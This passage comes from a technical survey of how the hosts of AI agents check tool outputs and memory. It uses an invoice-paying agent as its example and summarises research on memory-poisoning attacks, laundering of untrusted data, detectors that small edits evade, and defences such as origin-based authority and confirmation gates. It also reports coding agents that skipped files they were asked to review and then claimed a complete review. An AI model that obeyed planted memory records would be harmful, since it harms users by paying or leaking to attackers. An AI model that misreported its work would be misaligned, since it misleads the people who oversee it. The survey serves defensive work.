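The invoice agent could run into the same problem. If the tool that lists a supplier's open items returns at most three, it may show the three invoices and leave out a credit note for €500. The host would recompute the total, confirm €9,200 and pay €500 too much. To prevent this, every tool should report how much it searched, whether it truncated the list and which values are estimates.

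Identifiers need a type check in code. In one archive, all but two of the document numbers were also valid scan numbers for unrelated items, so looking up a document number as a scan number almost always returned a normal result instead of an error. The host can prevent this mistake by recording the type of each identifier and rejecting document numbers in fields for scan numbers.

Jeffries also published a prompt for finding such wording. With it, a coding agent lists every place where a program turns a tool's result into text for a model, and compares that text with what the code did. On the archive's own code, coding agents found both of the defects that were still present and twelve others. They also found one in OpenClaw, whose maintainers accepted a correction, and one in Hermes, another open-source agent system. Jeffries already knew the archive's defects when writing the prompt, so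 these results don't measure its detection rate. But the check is an easy way to begin, and it is needed only when the tools change.

### A second model as checker

A second model can bring different reasoning, different evidence or both. Different reasoning helps mainly with mistakes that the first model made on its own. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, and all six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. This result and the many errors that agents miss in their own work are both reasons not to have a model check a value it produced.

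In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance. The gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining two models.

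The two models also missed many of the same errors. In the runs that Song compared, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 56.7% of the errors, but they would have found about 64% if they had found errors independently. Some errors are harder for every model. About 70% of the reviewers' findings matched no planted error, although some of these may have been real defects. The experiment is small, and a program matched the findings to the errors.

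Two other studies measured how much models' mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly on one large set of benchmarks, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often if the models were more accurate. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes of three leading models that were judging agents' work, and found an average overlap of 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for programming. The results are compatible, since the first study counts only questions that both models got wrong and the second counts all mistakes. The second study is closer to what a builder needs because it concerns checking, and the low overlap it found offers some support for using different models.

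The checker should be at least as capable as the agent. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second model's disagreement to identify wrong answers. For one pair of models that differed by only one percentage point in accuracy, disagreement was slightly worse than chance at identifying them. The study didn't test checkers weaker than the model they checked.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which agents flagged explicit tool errors in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%. Adding a second model doesn't help if both models read the same false value. Jeffries's verifiers came from different companies and still accepted the same false answers. To check an exchange rate, the second model needs a rate from another publisher. To check an approval, it needs the manager's original message, not the agent's note about it.

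The host should also confirm that the checker did the work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites another study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files. If the host writes receipts for the checker's tool calls, it can check whether the checker opened the manager's message.

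*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a design in which models propose and carry out checks, but an ordinary program collects the evidence and decides whether each requirement has passed. If a check crashes or its source is unavailable, the program reports the requirement as "not verified". The invoice company needs this third result for days when the second exchange-rate publisher is offline. Without it, the host would have to treat an unchecked rate as either true or false.

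## Checking memory and stored files

By the fourth day, the invoice agent's only information about the second day is in its memory. Memory here includes the agent's stored notes and the summary that replaces old context, because the agent later reads both without seeing the material they came from.

Memory is harder to check than a tool output. The agent routinely rewrites its memory, so a change is not suspicious in itself. A false record can also cause harm weeks later, in an unrelated task. And nobody can tell from the wording of a note such as "manager approved the payment" whether the manager actually approved it.

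### Changes that look like the agent's own updates

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that run on a user's own computer and keep their instructions, memory and configuration in ordinary text files. In these attacks, a web page or e-mail tricks the agent into damaging the files itself. The difficulty is that every operation an attacker needs on a file R is one the agent also performs legitimately, which the paper writes as A(R) ⊆ L(R). Comparing a file with its stored digest can show that the file has changed, but not whether the change was an attack or a normal update.

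They classify the attacks along four axes:

- target: the agent's instructions, memory or configuration
- mechanism: modifying content, adding to it, deleting it, or changing the permissions so that the agent can't read it
- granularity: a whole file, tens to hundreds of bytes, about a line, or at most four bytes
- timing: a single write, a write during a burst of activity, a write in a quiet period, or many small writes over a long time

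An operating system can observe all of this without reading the file's contents. The first three axes have 23 combinations that make sense, each a kind of attack. Chen and colleagues turned these into 43 concrete file operations.

To learn what normal activity looks like, Chen and colleagues recorded a stripped-down version of OpenClaw, running on Gemini 3 Flash, doing four kinds of work. Each agent did 30 tasks in five different orders. The coding agent performed 29 operations on its own files, the research agent 42, the general assistant 98, and the operations agent, which often updates its configuration, 1,677. The researchers then inserted the attacks into these recordings.

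The simplest detector raised an alarm whenever a file's digest, size or permissions changed. It caught every attack, but flagged 84% of legitimate writes on average.

A second detector looked for unusual changes. It computed a score for each operation:

score = max(|δ − μₛ| / σₛ, |log Δt − μₜ| / σₜ)

Here δ is the change in file size and Δt the time since the last operation of the same type on that file. The means μ and standard deviations σ come from recordings of the same kind of work. The detector raised an alarm when the score was 2 or more, or when it had no record of that type of operation on that file.

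For 11 of the 23 kinds of attack, it caught at least 80% in all four kinds of work. For another eight, the lowest rate was between 50% and 80%. The remaining four fell below 50% in at least one kind of work, and all of them are small changes to memory:

| | Coding | Research | Operations | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying about a line | 70% | 80% | 42% | 53% |
| Modifying up to four bytes | 63% | 60% | 27% | 58% |
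| Adding about a line | 82% | 100% | 37% | 60% |
| Adding up to four bytes | 65% | 58% | 48% | 23% |
| False alarms on legitimate writes | 36% | 33% | 8% | 18% |

An attack stands out only if it differs from what the agent usually does. The operations agent makes many small changes to its memory, so a small malicious change looks normal. The detector caught a larger share of attacks on the coding and research agents, but it also flagged about a third of their legitimate writes because it had only about 17 examples to learn from. For the general assistant, it flagged 23% of the smallest malicious additions and 18% of legitimate writes, so an alarm is almost no evidence of that attack.

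A small edit can do serious damage without changing a file's size, as when an attacker gets the invoice agent to replace one account number in its notes with another of the same length.

Timing the write to fall in a burst of activity or a quiet period moved only two of the 23 kinds of attack to another detection class. Chen and colleagues did not test slow sequences of small writes because each write would look normal by itself.

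Locking files is more reliable where the agent doesn't need to change them. Making the instruction and configuration files read-only blocked 14 of the 23 kinds of attack. The coding and research agents could still make all their legitimate changes, but the general assistant could make only 69% of its legitimate changes and the operations agent only 11%. Locking the memory files as well blocked every attack, but it also stopped the agents from saving new memories.

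Backups can undo an attack once someone has noticed it. Restoring a backup repaired the damage in all 640 test cases, but in none of another 80 where the attack had also deleted the backups. The backups therefore belong under a separate user account, where the agent can't change or delete them.

Chen and colleagues recommend locking instructions and configuration, running the second detector on memory, and making a backup every 15 operations. They write that these measures close all but four kinds of attack. By their own standard of 80% detection, however, they close only 17 of the 23 kinds for the operations agent.

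### Screening records when the agent writes them

File sizes and timing can't show whether a new record is false, so a host might examine the text before storing it. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this with Aegis, a memory system from Karunanidhi's own company. Aegis checks the form of each new record, searches it for passwords and other sensitive data, compares it with patterns typical of injected commands, and can have a language model classify it.

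The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answer to each question is buried in a chat history of about 50 sessions. For each of 120 questions, a model invented a wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges asserting it. For example, one user has 20 Spotify playlists, but the added exchanges give the number as 15. The added exchanges contain no instructions and were not tailored to the search method.

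These 360 false records made up 1.2% of the memory, and accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. For each question, the system passed the 15 best matches to the answering model. Three of these (20%) were false records, and a false record ranked first for every question.

The attack was small, but the attacker knew the questions and added three false records for each, worded much like the question. The same number of false statements on random subjects would presumably do much less damage.

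The screening rejected none of the 360 records, although the same filter caught 83.2% of hidden instructions in another benchmark and flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words. Karunanidhi argues that a better filter of the same kind would also fail, because a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. To reject "15 playlists", the filter would need the user's actual playlist count.

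A host could compare each new record with the existing ones, but Karunanidhi did not test this. The same memory held the correct number, so a comparison could have found the conflict between 20 and 15. But a conflict doesn't show which record is right, and many conflicts are legitimate because users do add playlists.

A write-time check can also record where the text came from. Aegis labels what the user said as internal, and tool outputs, web pages and messages from other agents as untrusted. A program that writes to memory can give its record a lower label than its own, but not a higher one. The label describes the channel the text came through, not whether the text is true.

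### Ranking records by origin when the agent reads them

Aegis uses these labels when it searches the memory. Leaving out some smaller terms, it ranks each record by

score = wₛ · similarity + wₜ · trust

where similarity measures how well the record matches the question, and trust is 0 for untrusted records and 0.7 for internal ones. An untrusted record overtakes an internal one when its lead in similarity exceeds 0.7 · wₜ / wₛ.

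With Aegis's default weights (wₜ = 0.15 and wₛ = 0.60), the necessary lead is 0.175. The false records had a lead of 0.32 because their wording followed the questions, so the defence made no measurable difference. Karunanidhi then raised wₜ to 0.35 and lowered wₛ to 0.45, which increased the necessary lead to 0.544, and tested the new weights on three versions of the memory.

| Contents of the memory | Accuracy without origin ranking | wₜ = 0.15 | wₜ = 0.35 |
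|---|---|---|---|
| False records labelled untrusted, all others internal | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.475 |
| The same, but with 19% of the memory harmless and also labelled untrusted | 0.317 | Not tested | 0.700 |
| No false records, but the correct answers labelled untrusted | 0.858 | Not tested | 0.042 |

The 0.700 result overstates how well the filtering works, because the harmless untrusted records never contained the answer and removing them also removed distractions. In the last version, the ranking removed every record with a correct answer for all 120 questions. With those records gone, 96.2% of the model's replies correctly stated that it couldn't answer.

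Karunanidhi concludes that this kind of weight has no usable setting. The tests cover only two values, but the same reasoning applies to values between them. A weight large enough to cancel a lead of 0.32 also puts every untrusted record below internal records that match the question much less well. A history of 250 exchanges will usually contain enough of these internal records to fill the 15 places.

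As an alternative, Karunanidhi proposes, but has not built, a quota on untrusted records. Some places would always be kept for these records, so the ranking couldn't completely exclude a correct answer in one of them, and a close match couldn't get them more places. The quota would have to be small, because with three places out of 15, all three false records in this test would still have reached the model.

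### Watching what the agent does after reading its memory

A host can also ignore the text and look for suspicious sequences of tool calls. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026), the sequence is a memory lookup followed by an outgoing message. If an attacker's address is available only through a memory tool, the agent has to look it up before it can send anything there. Leong found that the lookup came first in all 289 successful attacks.

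Many hosts search the memory and insert the results into the context without the agent calling a memory tool, so the log of tool calls contains no lookup. In one test of such a design, the sequence was missing from all 141 successful attacks.

Even with a complete log, the detector failed as a standalone check because agents also look things up in memory before sending legitimate messages. Across 13 models, it flagged 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless runs. If one run in 100 is an attack, at most 3.85% of its alarms are correct. A rule against unfamiliar recipients flagged all 129 legitimate e-mails to outside businesses, and requiring both a memory lookup and an unfamiliar recipient still flagged 45%.

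An earlier version of the paper recommended the sequence as a first filter, but Leong has withdrawn that recommendation. The filter would be useless for the invoice agent, because that agent's task is to look up a supplier's details and then pay.

The host should still log every retrieval, including its own. Without that log, it can't determine which records were in the agent's context when the agent chose an account number.

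### How a planted record spreads

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a single planted text reaches in five memory systems. The text contains an instruction, such as to recommend a certain hotel or send $10 to the attacker's account, so it is easier to recognise than a plain false statement. It appears once, at the end of a tool output in the first task. Every later task starts with an empty context, so the text can affect it only through memory.

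The tests compared a plain version with an optimised one, which another model had revised repeatedly to suit the memory system. The results below are for GPT-5.6-Luna on series of tasks from the same field, such as banking.

| Memory system | Runs in which the system stored the plain text | Later tasks in which it returned the plain text | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed, plain text | Same, optimised text |
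|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

How much planted text a memory system stores is, on its own, a poor guide to the risk that agents will obey it. Graphiti stores almost every planted text, but its search returns short facts extracted from the records, and these often leave out the instruction. Long histories also reduce this risk. When the memory already held about 50 conversations and the tasks came from several fields, agents obeyed planted instructions in at most 5.3% of later tasks. With Memora, however, they still obeyed at least once in 45% of the runs.

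A host that checks records as the agent reads them has to check everything that enters the context, including text the search didn't select. Memora, for example, can return a harmless fact together with the conversation it came from, and that conversation may contain planted text.

Deleting the original record may not be enough either. Depending on the system, 37% to 63% of the retrievals that returned the optimised text included a copy from a later record. An agent that obeys the instruction may describe what it did in its notes and later find the instruction there as an apparent precedent. To remove the copies, the host needs to know which records derive from which.

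Yang and colleagues did not test any defences, so their figures show how exposed these systems are without one.

### Limiting what a record can authorise

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that a host should assume some memory records are false and limit what any unverified record can make the agent do, rather than treat memory integrity as a detection problem.

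One of Louck's experiments supports the argument. A language model rated memory records from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and Louck varied the rating at which the host blocked an action. The strictest tested setting that blocked no legitimate actions still let 25.9% of the attacks through. To stop every attack, the host had to block every legitimate action too.

Louck's own system, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), assigns each record an authority according to its origin when the agent writes it. Records from the user or a trusted tool can support an action. The agent's own notes can inform its work, and text from outside has no authority at all. Before a consequential action, the system does the following:

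1. It identifies the value that matters, such as the recipient's account.
2. It looks for untrusted records behind that value, and allows the action if there are none.
3. If there are some, it counts the trusted sources that independently confirm the value, and allows the action if there are at least two.
4. Otherwise it asks the user to approve this exact action. The approval covers the tool, the value and the amount, and works only once.

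The remaining danger is laundering, where untrusted data comes to look trusted. This can happen when the agent summarises an untrusted e-mail or when a trusted tool repeats a number it received as input. An attacker may also plant several records that agree with each other. In TMA-NM, as in PACT, a summary or tool output takes the lowest authority among its inputs. TMA-NM also gives no weight to agreement between untrusted records.

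Louck compared this with simplified versions of three other approaches on eight models.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate, confirmed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Tracing how a record was derived | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Tracking origins within one session only | 84% | 68% | 100% |
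| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The other defences are Louck's reconstructions, and some of the difference comes from their default settings. By default, the tracing method treated a record as trusted when it found no clear link to a source. A stricter version that rejected such records stopped all laundering through summaries, but it still let through 74% of the attacks in which a trusted tool repeated the value. It also blocked legitimate actions whose sources were unclear.

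TMA-NM's 0% attack success rate follows from its rule as long as the origin labels are correct, and the main benchmark supplied correct labels. A more realistic test used Mem0, which rewrites records as it stores them. The attack success rate was 50.0% without a defence and 0% with TMA-NM, in 96 runs each. The rewriting did not affect the labels because TMA-NM keeps them in its own log, outside the stored text.

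Louck also had a program check every reachable state of a small model of the system, with three memory records, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming sources. None of the 3,270 states allowed an untrusted record to cause an action without the required confirmation. A further machine-checked step extends this result towards larger systems, but part of that argument was done by hand.

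The guarantee depends on the host labelling every channel correctly and on the confirming sources being independent. In Louck's tests, no attack succeeded when the attacker controlled one trusted source, but 67% succeeded when the attacker controlled two independent ones. The system counts two sources run by the same organisation as one, because an attacker controlling both would be just as dangerous if they were counted separately.

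The rule severely limits how summaries can be used. If the context contains a single web page, a summary of the whole context has no more authority than that page, and neither does any value in the summary, including the account number from the supplier record. The host can avoid this by labelling each value separately.

It is also unknown how often a real action would have two independent trusted sources. The invoice company has its supplier record and perhaps a confirmation service at its bank. For most other values, the agent would have to ask a person if it couldn't trust the record.

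### Confirming a value before the agent can read it

TMA-NM lets the agent read untrusted records and intervenes only when the agent acts. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design in which the agent doesn't see an untrusted record until someone has confirmed it. Only text the user typed is trusted from the start.

In PerMIT, a protected model plans the work and calls tools, while a second model without tools searches the untrusted part of memory. When the second model finds something, the protected model receives only a handle, a reference that it can pass on but not read. To use the content, the protected model has to send the handle to a confirmation gate. The gate shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or another language model accepts or rejects the value.

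Jiang and colleagues prove two properties for a single user and had the proof assistant Lean check them. Action Integrity means that every argument of a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value that someone confirmed, character for character, for that tool. Reasoning Integrity concerns two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that are identical except for their untrusted content:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

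DT is the complete record of what the gate displayed and how the person or model decided, and Beh is everything the protected model did. If the displays and decisions were the same in both runs, so was the protected model's behavior. Untrusted text can therefore influence the agent only through something a person could have seen.

Both proofs assume that the host labels sources correctly, that stored records never change and that the gate displays values accurately. They also treat every confirmed value as trusted, so the guarantee does not cover values confirmed by mistake at the gate.

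A confirmation in PerMIT is broader than one in TMA-NM because it remains valid for the same value and tool, whatever the task, time or other arguments. If the manager confirms supplier A's account for the payment tool, the agent could later use that account to pay supplier B's invoice without asking again. So the company would still need the earlier rule that ties the recipient to the supplier's identification number.

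PerMIT was tested against Trojan Hippo, an attack that plants text in an agent's memory, where it stays inactive until a later session and then makes the agent leak data. No attack succeeded, even when a small language model made the gate's decisions.

Users can also share their confirmations, so that once enough of them have confirmed a record for a tool, others can use the record without checking it themselves. Jiang and colleagues show that the risk of accepting a poisoned record falls as the community grows, but the result depends on how accurate the people or models checking the records are. If they all make the same mistake, it spreads to the users who rely on their confirmations.

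### When the harm is a wrong answer

Karunanidhi's false records never caused an unauthorised action. They made the agent give wrong answers, and limits on authority help much less with that.

TMA-NM wouldn't stop the answer "15 playlists", because giving an answer isn't a consequential action under its rules. Louck reports that false records continued to bias answers strongly under every defence, including TMA-NM, and accepts this as a limit of the design. TMA-NM can show a record's origin with the answer, which may warn a person. This is unlikely to help the model much, since reliability labels on search results had little effect in the tests described earlier.

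PerMIT offers more protection, because a false record can't affect the answer until it has passed the gate. But the user or language model deciding whether to let the record through has to know whether it is true. A user who asks for the number of playlists doesn't remember it, so they can't check the record. A language model that sees only the record, the question and the source has much the same limitation as Karunanidhi's filter. The result on Trojan Hippo doesn't show that the gate would stop a wrong number, because a request to leak data is easier to recognise. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit: "Trust denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness."

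A false record can also cause harm by preventing an action. If the invoice agent's memory wrongly lists the supplier as paid, the agent may not make the payment. There is then no payment call to check, and the first sign of trouble is a reminder from the supplier.

Answers need the checks from the previous section, which compare a value with independent evidence. Memory can make these checks easier if it stores references instead of copies. The invoice agent could remember the supplier's identification number and look up the account each time, and keep a link to the manager's message instead of its own note that the payment was approved. The host could require a matching entry in the bank statement before reporting that an invoice is paid.

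Some facts exist only in memory, such as a preference that a user mentioned three months ago. The host can store the user's original words, with their date and origin, next to the agent's note and have the agent answer from those words. If only untrusted records support an answer, the agent should name their source or reply that it doesn't know. Replying that it doesn't know will sometimes withhold a correct answer, as the strict ranking did in Karunanidhi's test, so the company should reserve that reply for questions where a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer.

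## What is lost when the critical data is not known beforehand

The invoice company can list its critical data because its agent does the same job every month. In many other tasks, nobody can say at the start which values will matter. How much protection is lost depends on the type of check.

| Check | What the host can do without a list | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | Record every value | Little, mainly some storage and computing time |
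| Origin rule | Use fixed rules for each tool, or have a model write rules for each task | Completed tasks if the rules are too strict, security if they are too loose |
| Truth check | Check every value, a random sample or a guessed list | The most, because it either misses altered values or raises too many false alarms |

### Why nobody may know which values matter

In an open-ended task, there may be no payment or other consequential action to work back from to identify the critical data. If a manager asks an agent to find out why sales fell in March, any figure it reads could affect the answer.

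Plans also change during a task. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, note that an agent told to pay the bill in a certain file can predict both steps, reading the file and sending the money. They found that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test PACT, require planning along the way. All 60 of their own tasks require it. For example, a shop may ask the agent to log in before paying, and a one-time password may arrive by e-mail. Someone listing the critical data for a purchase beforehand would not have included that password. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that have to consult new documentation and switch to another service address when a call fails, and says that listing all such errors in advance is often infeasible.

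A value can also become critical after the agent has read it. Suppose the invoice agent reads the delivery note for the third invoice on the first day, when no decision depends on the note. On the second day the manager approves the payment on condition that the delivery has arrived, so whether the agent may pay now depends on the date on that note. If the host kept no record of the note on the first day, it can't make a reliable one now, because the agent's copy may already have changed.

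### Recording every value

Digests avoid this problem because the host can compute them without knowing what the data is for. If every tool call had one of Basu's receipts, the delivery note would already be on record when the manager mentioned it. Recording every call adds little overhead. In a small test in *Actions with Receipts* (2026), a receipt added three tokens and one call to a verifier, with no extra tool calls. Adding 200 records to Bindschaedler and colleagues' chained log would take about a hundredth of a second.

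False alarms are also rare as long as the host uses a fixed format. The checker in *Actions with Receipts* rejected tampering in all 144 trials. By design, it accepted all 16 adversarially worded claims, because it doesn't check whether the evidence supports a claim.

However, the host has to cover every channel. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) notes that signing only memory records still lets an attacker deliver the same false content as a fake tool output. The host should also keep the complete outputs, because it can't know which field it will need to compare later. The method suits only data that should stay the same, which excludes the agent's own memory files.

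Part of the loss remains even if the host requires every argument of a payment to include a reference to its receipt, because the delivery date isn't an argument of the payment. It only affects the agent's decision to pay, so the record helps only if the agent or the host looks the date up again before that decision.

### Origin rules without a list

Someone has to identify an argument as sensitive before the host can restrict its origin. For tool calls, this is often possible even when the task is unknown. In ROPE, the origin check by Ma and colleagues, the list of sensitive arguments is the same for every task, and only the permitted origins vary.

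A rule that every argument must have a source cannot replace the list of critical data. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between arguments that an agent derives from its context and arguments that it generates, which can be useful without a direct source. If the invoice agent writes a covering e-mail to the supplier, the wording appears in no earlier text, so the rule would block it.

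A builder who fixes the permitted sources of critical data before the task starts has to guess what the agent will need. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* discusses a rule that allows a payment's recipient to come only from the user's first request. This rule blocks a legitimate extension of the task in which the recipient comes from another source.

Li and colleagues measured the loss from such guesses by running GPT-4o on their 60 tasks with several defences that restrict what an agent may do.

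| Defence | How it sets its limits | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | Plans the task first, then has a validator judge departures from the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Tool Filter | Selects the tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Sets tool permissions and updates them during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0.0% | 0.0% |

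Tool Filter removed tools that looked unnecessary at the start but became essential later. CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent failed every task. Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so the figures don't measure how many tasks the agents could have completed if a user had approved blocked steps.

Updating the rules during the task could remedy this, but the evidence is mixed. In the tests reported in *Progent* (2025), the system completed more tasks and was more secure when it could extend its rules than when they stayed fixed. Progent could also update its rules in the AgentDyn test, but it performed poorly there. Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of tools, which made it hard to assign the right permissions. The errors accumulated over long tasks until Progent had blocked almost every useful tool.

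The attacks in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* are closer to the invoice example because they keep the intended action and change an argument, such as the recipient. The agent, Qwen3.6-27B, did 144 tasks both with and without such an attack. Without a defence, 134 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 130 of the attack-free tasks. With CaMeL and its policies, one attack succeeded and the agent completed 63. With AuthorityFlow, which works out for each task which sources may determine which values, 13 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 119. The two defences differ in many other ways, so the comparison only suggests what a builder gains and loses by deciding the permitted sources separately for each task.

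No study appears to have run the same integrity check both with and without a known list of critical data. The closest is *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which sorts AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user's request specifies. Some requests name the action and all its arguments, some require the agent to read arguments such as the amount from a file, and some leave the action open, as when the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list. Filters that look for injected commands did much worse on the open requests. With GPT-4o-mini and attacks adapted to the defence, 17.3% of attacks got past the filter PIGuard when the request was fully specified, and 54.2% when the action was open. With ROPE, Progent and DRIFT, at most 11% of attacks succeeded for any kind of request, although agents completed fewer tasks.

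This is indirect evidence, because the tasks in the three groups also differ in other ways and the attacks used hidden instructions instead of false values. Four of the six authors also developed ROPE. But the evidence fits the other results. When a request leaves a lot unspecified, strict origin rules still stop most attacks, but the agent fails more legitimate tasks.

### Truth checks on 200 values

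Truth checks are slow and sometimes wrong, so checking every value is a poor substitute for having a list of the critical ones. In Tao and Yin's test, a plain second attempt added about 19 seconds. If each check took that long, checking 5 values would take about a minute and a half, and checking 200 would take over an hour.

The false alarms are a bigger problem. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. An agent handles 200 values, 5 of them critical, and someone has altered one of the 5. For each value it examines, the check detects an alteration with probability d = 0.95 and raises a false alarm on a correct value with probability f = 0.01. The errors are independent. If the host checks k values, and these include the altered one with probability c, then

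D = c · d

F = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

D is the probability that the check flags the altered value, and F is the share of clean runs with at least one false alarm.

| Values checked | k | c | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 critical values, known beforehand | 5 | 1 | 95% | 4.9% |
| All 200 | 200 | 1 | 95% | 86.6% |
| 20 chosen at random | 20 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 18.2% |
| 10 that a model or program thinks are critical | 10 | 0.8 | 76% | 9.6% |

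Checking all 200 values finds the alteration as often as checking the known 5, but it interrupts almost seven in eight clean runs. To bring that down to 4.9%, the false alarm rate per value would have to fall from 1% to about 0.025%. A builder can usually lower that rate by making the check less sensitive, but then the check misses more alterations.

Random sampling keeps the number of checks small but misses most alterations. Checking 5 random values would catch the altered value only 2.4% of the time, with as many false alarms as checking the 5 known critical values. Sampling is more useful against a fault that recurs. If a tool corrupts one value in every run and the host checks a new random 20 each time, the chance of catching the fault at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − 0.095)ⁿ. This reaches 50% after 7 runs and 95% after 30. By then the company may have made 29 wrong payments, so sampling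 can reveal a faulty tool but can't reliably protect any single payment.

The guessed list comes closest to the known one. Its result depends almost entirely on c, the probability that the guess includes the altered value.

### When altered values are rare

Most runs contain no altered value, and this makes each alarm less informative. If a share p of runs contains one, the share of alarms that are real is

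p · D / (p · D + (1 − p) · F).

(This leaves out the few altered runs in which only a correct value sets off the alarm.)

If one run in 1,000 is altered, 100,000 runs include 100 altered ones. The host would find 95 of them whether it checked only the 5 values known to be critical or all 200 values. Checking the 5 would also raise false alarms in about 4,900 runs, while checking all 200 would raise them in about 86,500. About 1.9% of alarms would therefore be real when the host checks the 5 values, and about 0.11% when it checks all 200.

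Computer security had this problem long before AI agents did. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, it can flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms are to be real. If it flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that people would then ignore them.

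The detection rate affects this result much less. If the detector catches 70% of intrusions rather than all, the share of real alarms falls only from about 67% to 58%. A builder who has no list should therefore work on reducing false alarms first, which has proved difficult. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) puts the false alarm rate of most intrusion detectors based on machine learning at around 1 in 100, the rate in the 200-value example, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000.

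Digests do far better by the same formula. If formatting errors caused a false alarm in one comparison in a million, the host could compare all 200 values and raise a false alarm in only 0.02% of clean runs. More than 80% of its alarms would be real.

### When errors are not independent

The 86.6% figure assumes that false alarms occur independently for each value. In practice they often come in groups, for example when a supplier changes its date format and every date from that supplier fails the check. Suppose the 200 values came from ten tools, and each tool had a 1% chance of triggering false alarms on all its values at once. Only 9.6% of clean runs would then have at least one false alarm. The average would still be two false flags per run, but a person could often deal with a whole group at once.

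Missed alterations can also come in groups, and then further checking doesn't help. *ProbeID* (2026) gives an example. Its method needs no list of critical values because it tests the tools themselves. Before an agent uses a tool, the method sends the tool test inputs and compares the answers with those of a trusted version. The researchers replaced the trusted tools with versions that returned altered values, and ran 16 tasks. Without the test, 93 of 1,476 calls returned a false value, compared with 20 of 1,159 when the test was used. The method also refused another 102 calls.

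All 20 remaining errors came from two tools. One needed a stored object that the test inputs never created, and the other accepted only seven different test inputs. Neither set of inputs revealed the change, so both tools would have passed however many tests the host ran. The agents' measured task success was 100% with and without the false values, so that score would not have alerted anyone.

A second check would help greatly if its errors were independent of the first's. The host could run the first check on all 200 values, then run a different check on only the flagged ones, usually two or three per run. If it raised an alarm only when both checks found a problem, the false alarm rate per value would fall to 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. False alarms would then affect 2.0% of clean runs instead of 86.6%, while detection would fall only from 95% to about 90%.

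This works only if the second check uses independent evidence. If it uses the same false evidence, as in Tao and Yin's controlled test, it will cancel a correct alarm.

### An attacker who knows what the host checks

So far, the altered value has been picked at random, but an attacker can choose it and will prefer one that the host doesn't check. Knowing the list doesn't help the attacker if it covers every value that could cause harm. But the guessed list of 10, which detects 76% of random alterations, detects none by an attacker who knows which critical value it left out. The attacker could learn this without seeing the list, by trying a few alterations to see which get through.

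A random sample still catches 9.5% of single alterations when the attacker knows the method, as long as the host draws the sample after the values arrive and keeps it out of the model's context. If the host checks the 10 values it guesses are critical and a random 20 of the other 190, an attacker who deliberately alters a value outside the guessed 10 faces a 10% chance of detection instead of zero. The extra checks raise the share of clean runs with a false alarm from 9.6% to 26.0%.

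A safer design still works when the attacker knows the list. Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every detail of ROPE. An attacker who knows that the recipient must come from the supplier record still has to get a false number into that record. Knowing that the host records every tool output doesn't help an attacker who lacks the secret key.

Frequent false alarms give an attacker another opportunity. Axelsson mentions the old advice to get past burglar alarms during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. If a check interrupts 87% of clean runs, the employee who has to approve each payment will soon be just as used to false alarms.

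## Finding the critical data while the agent works

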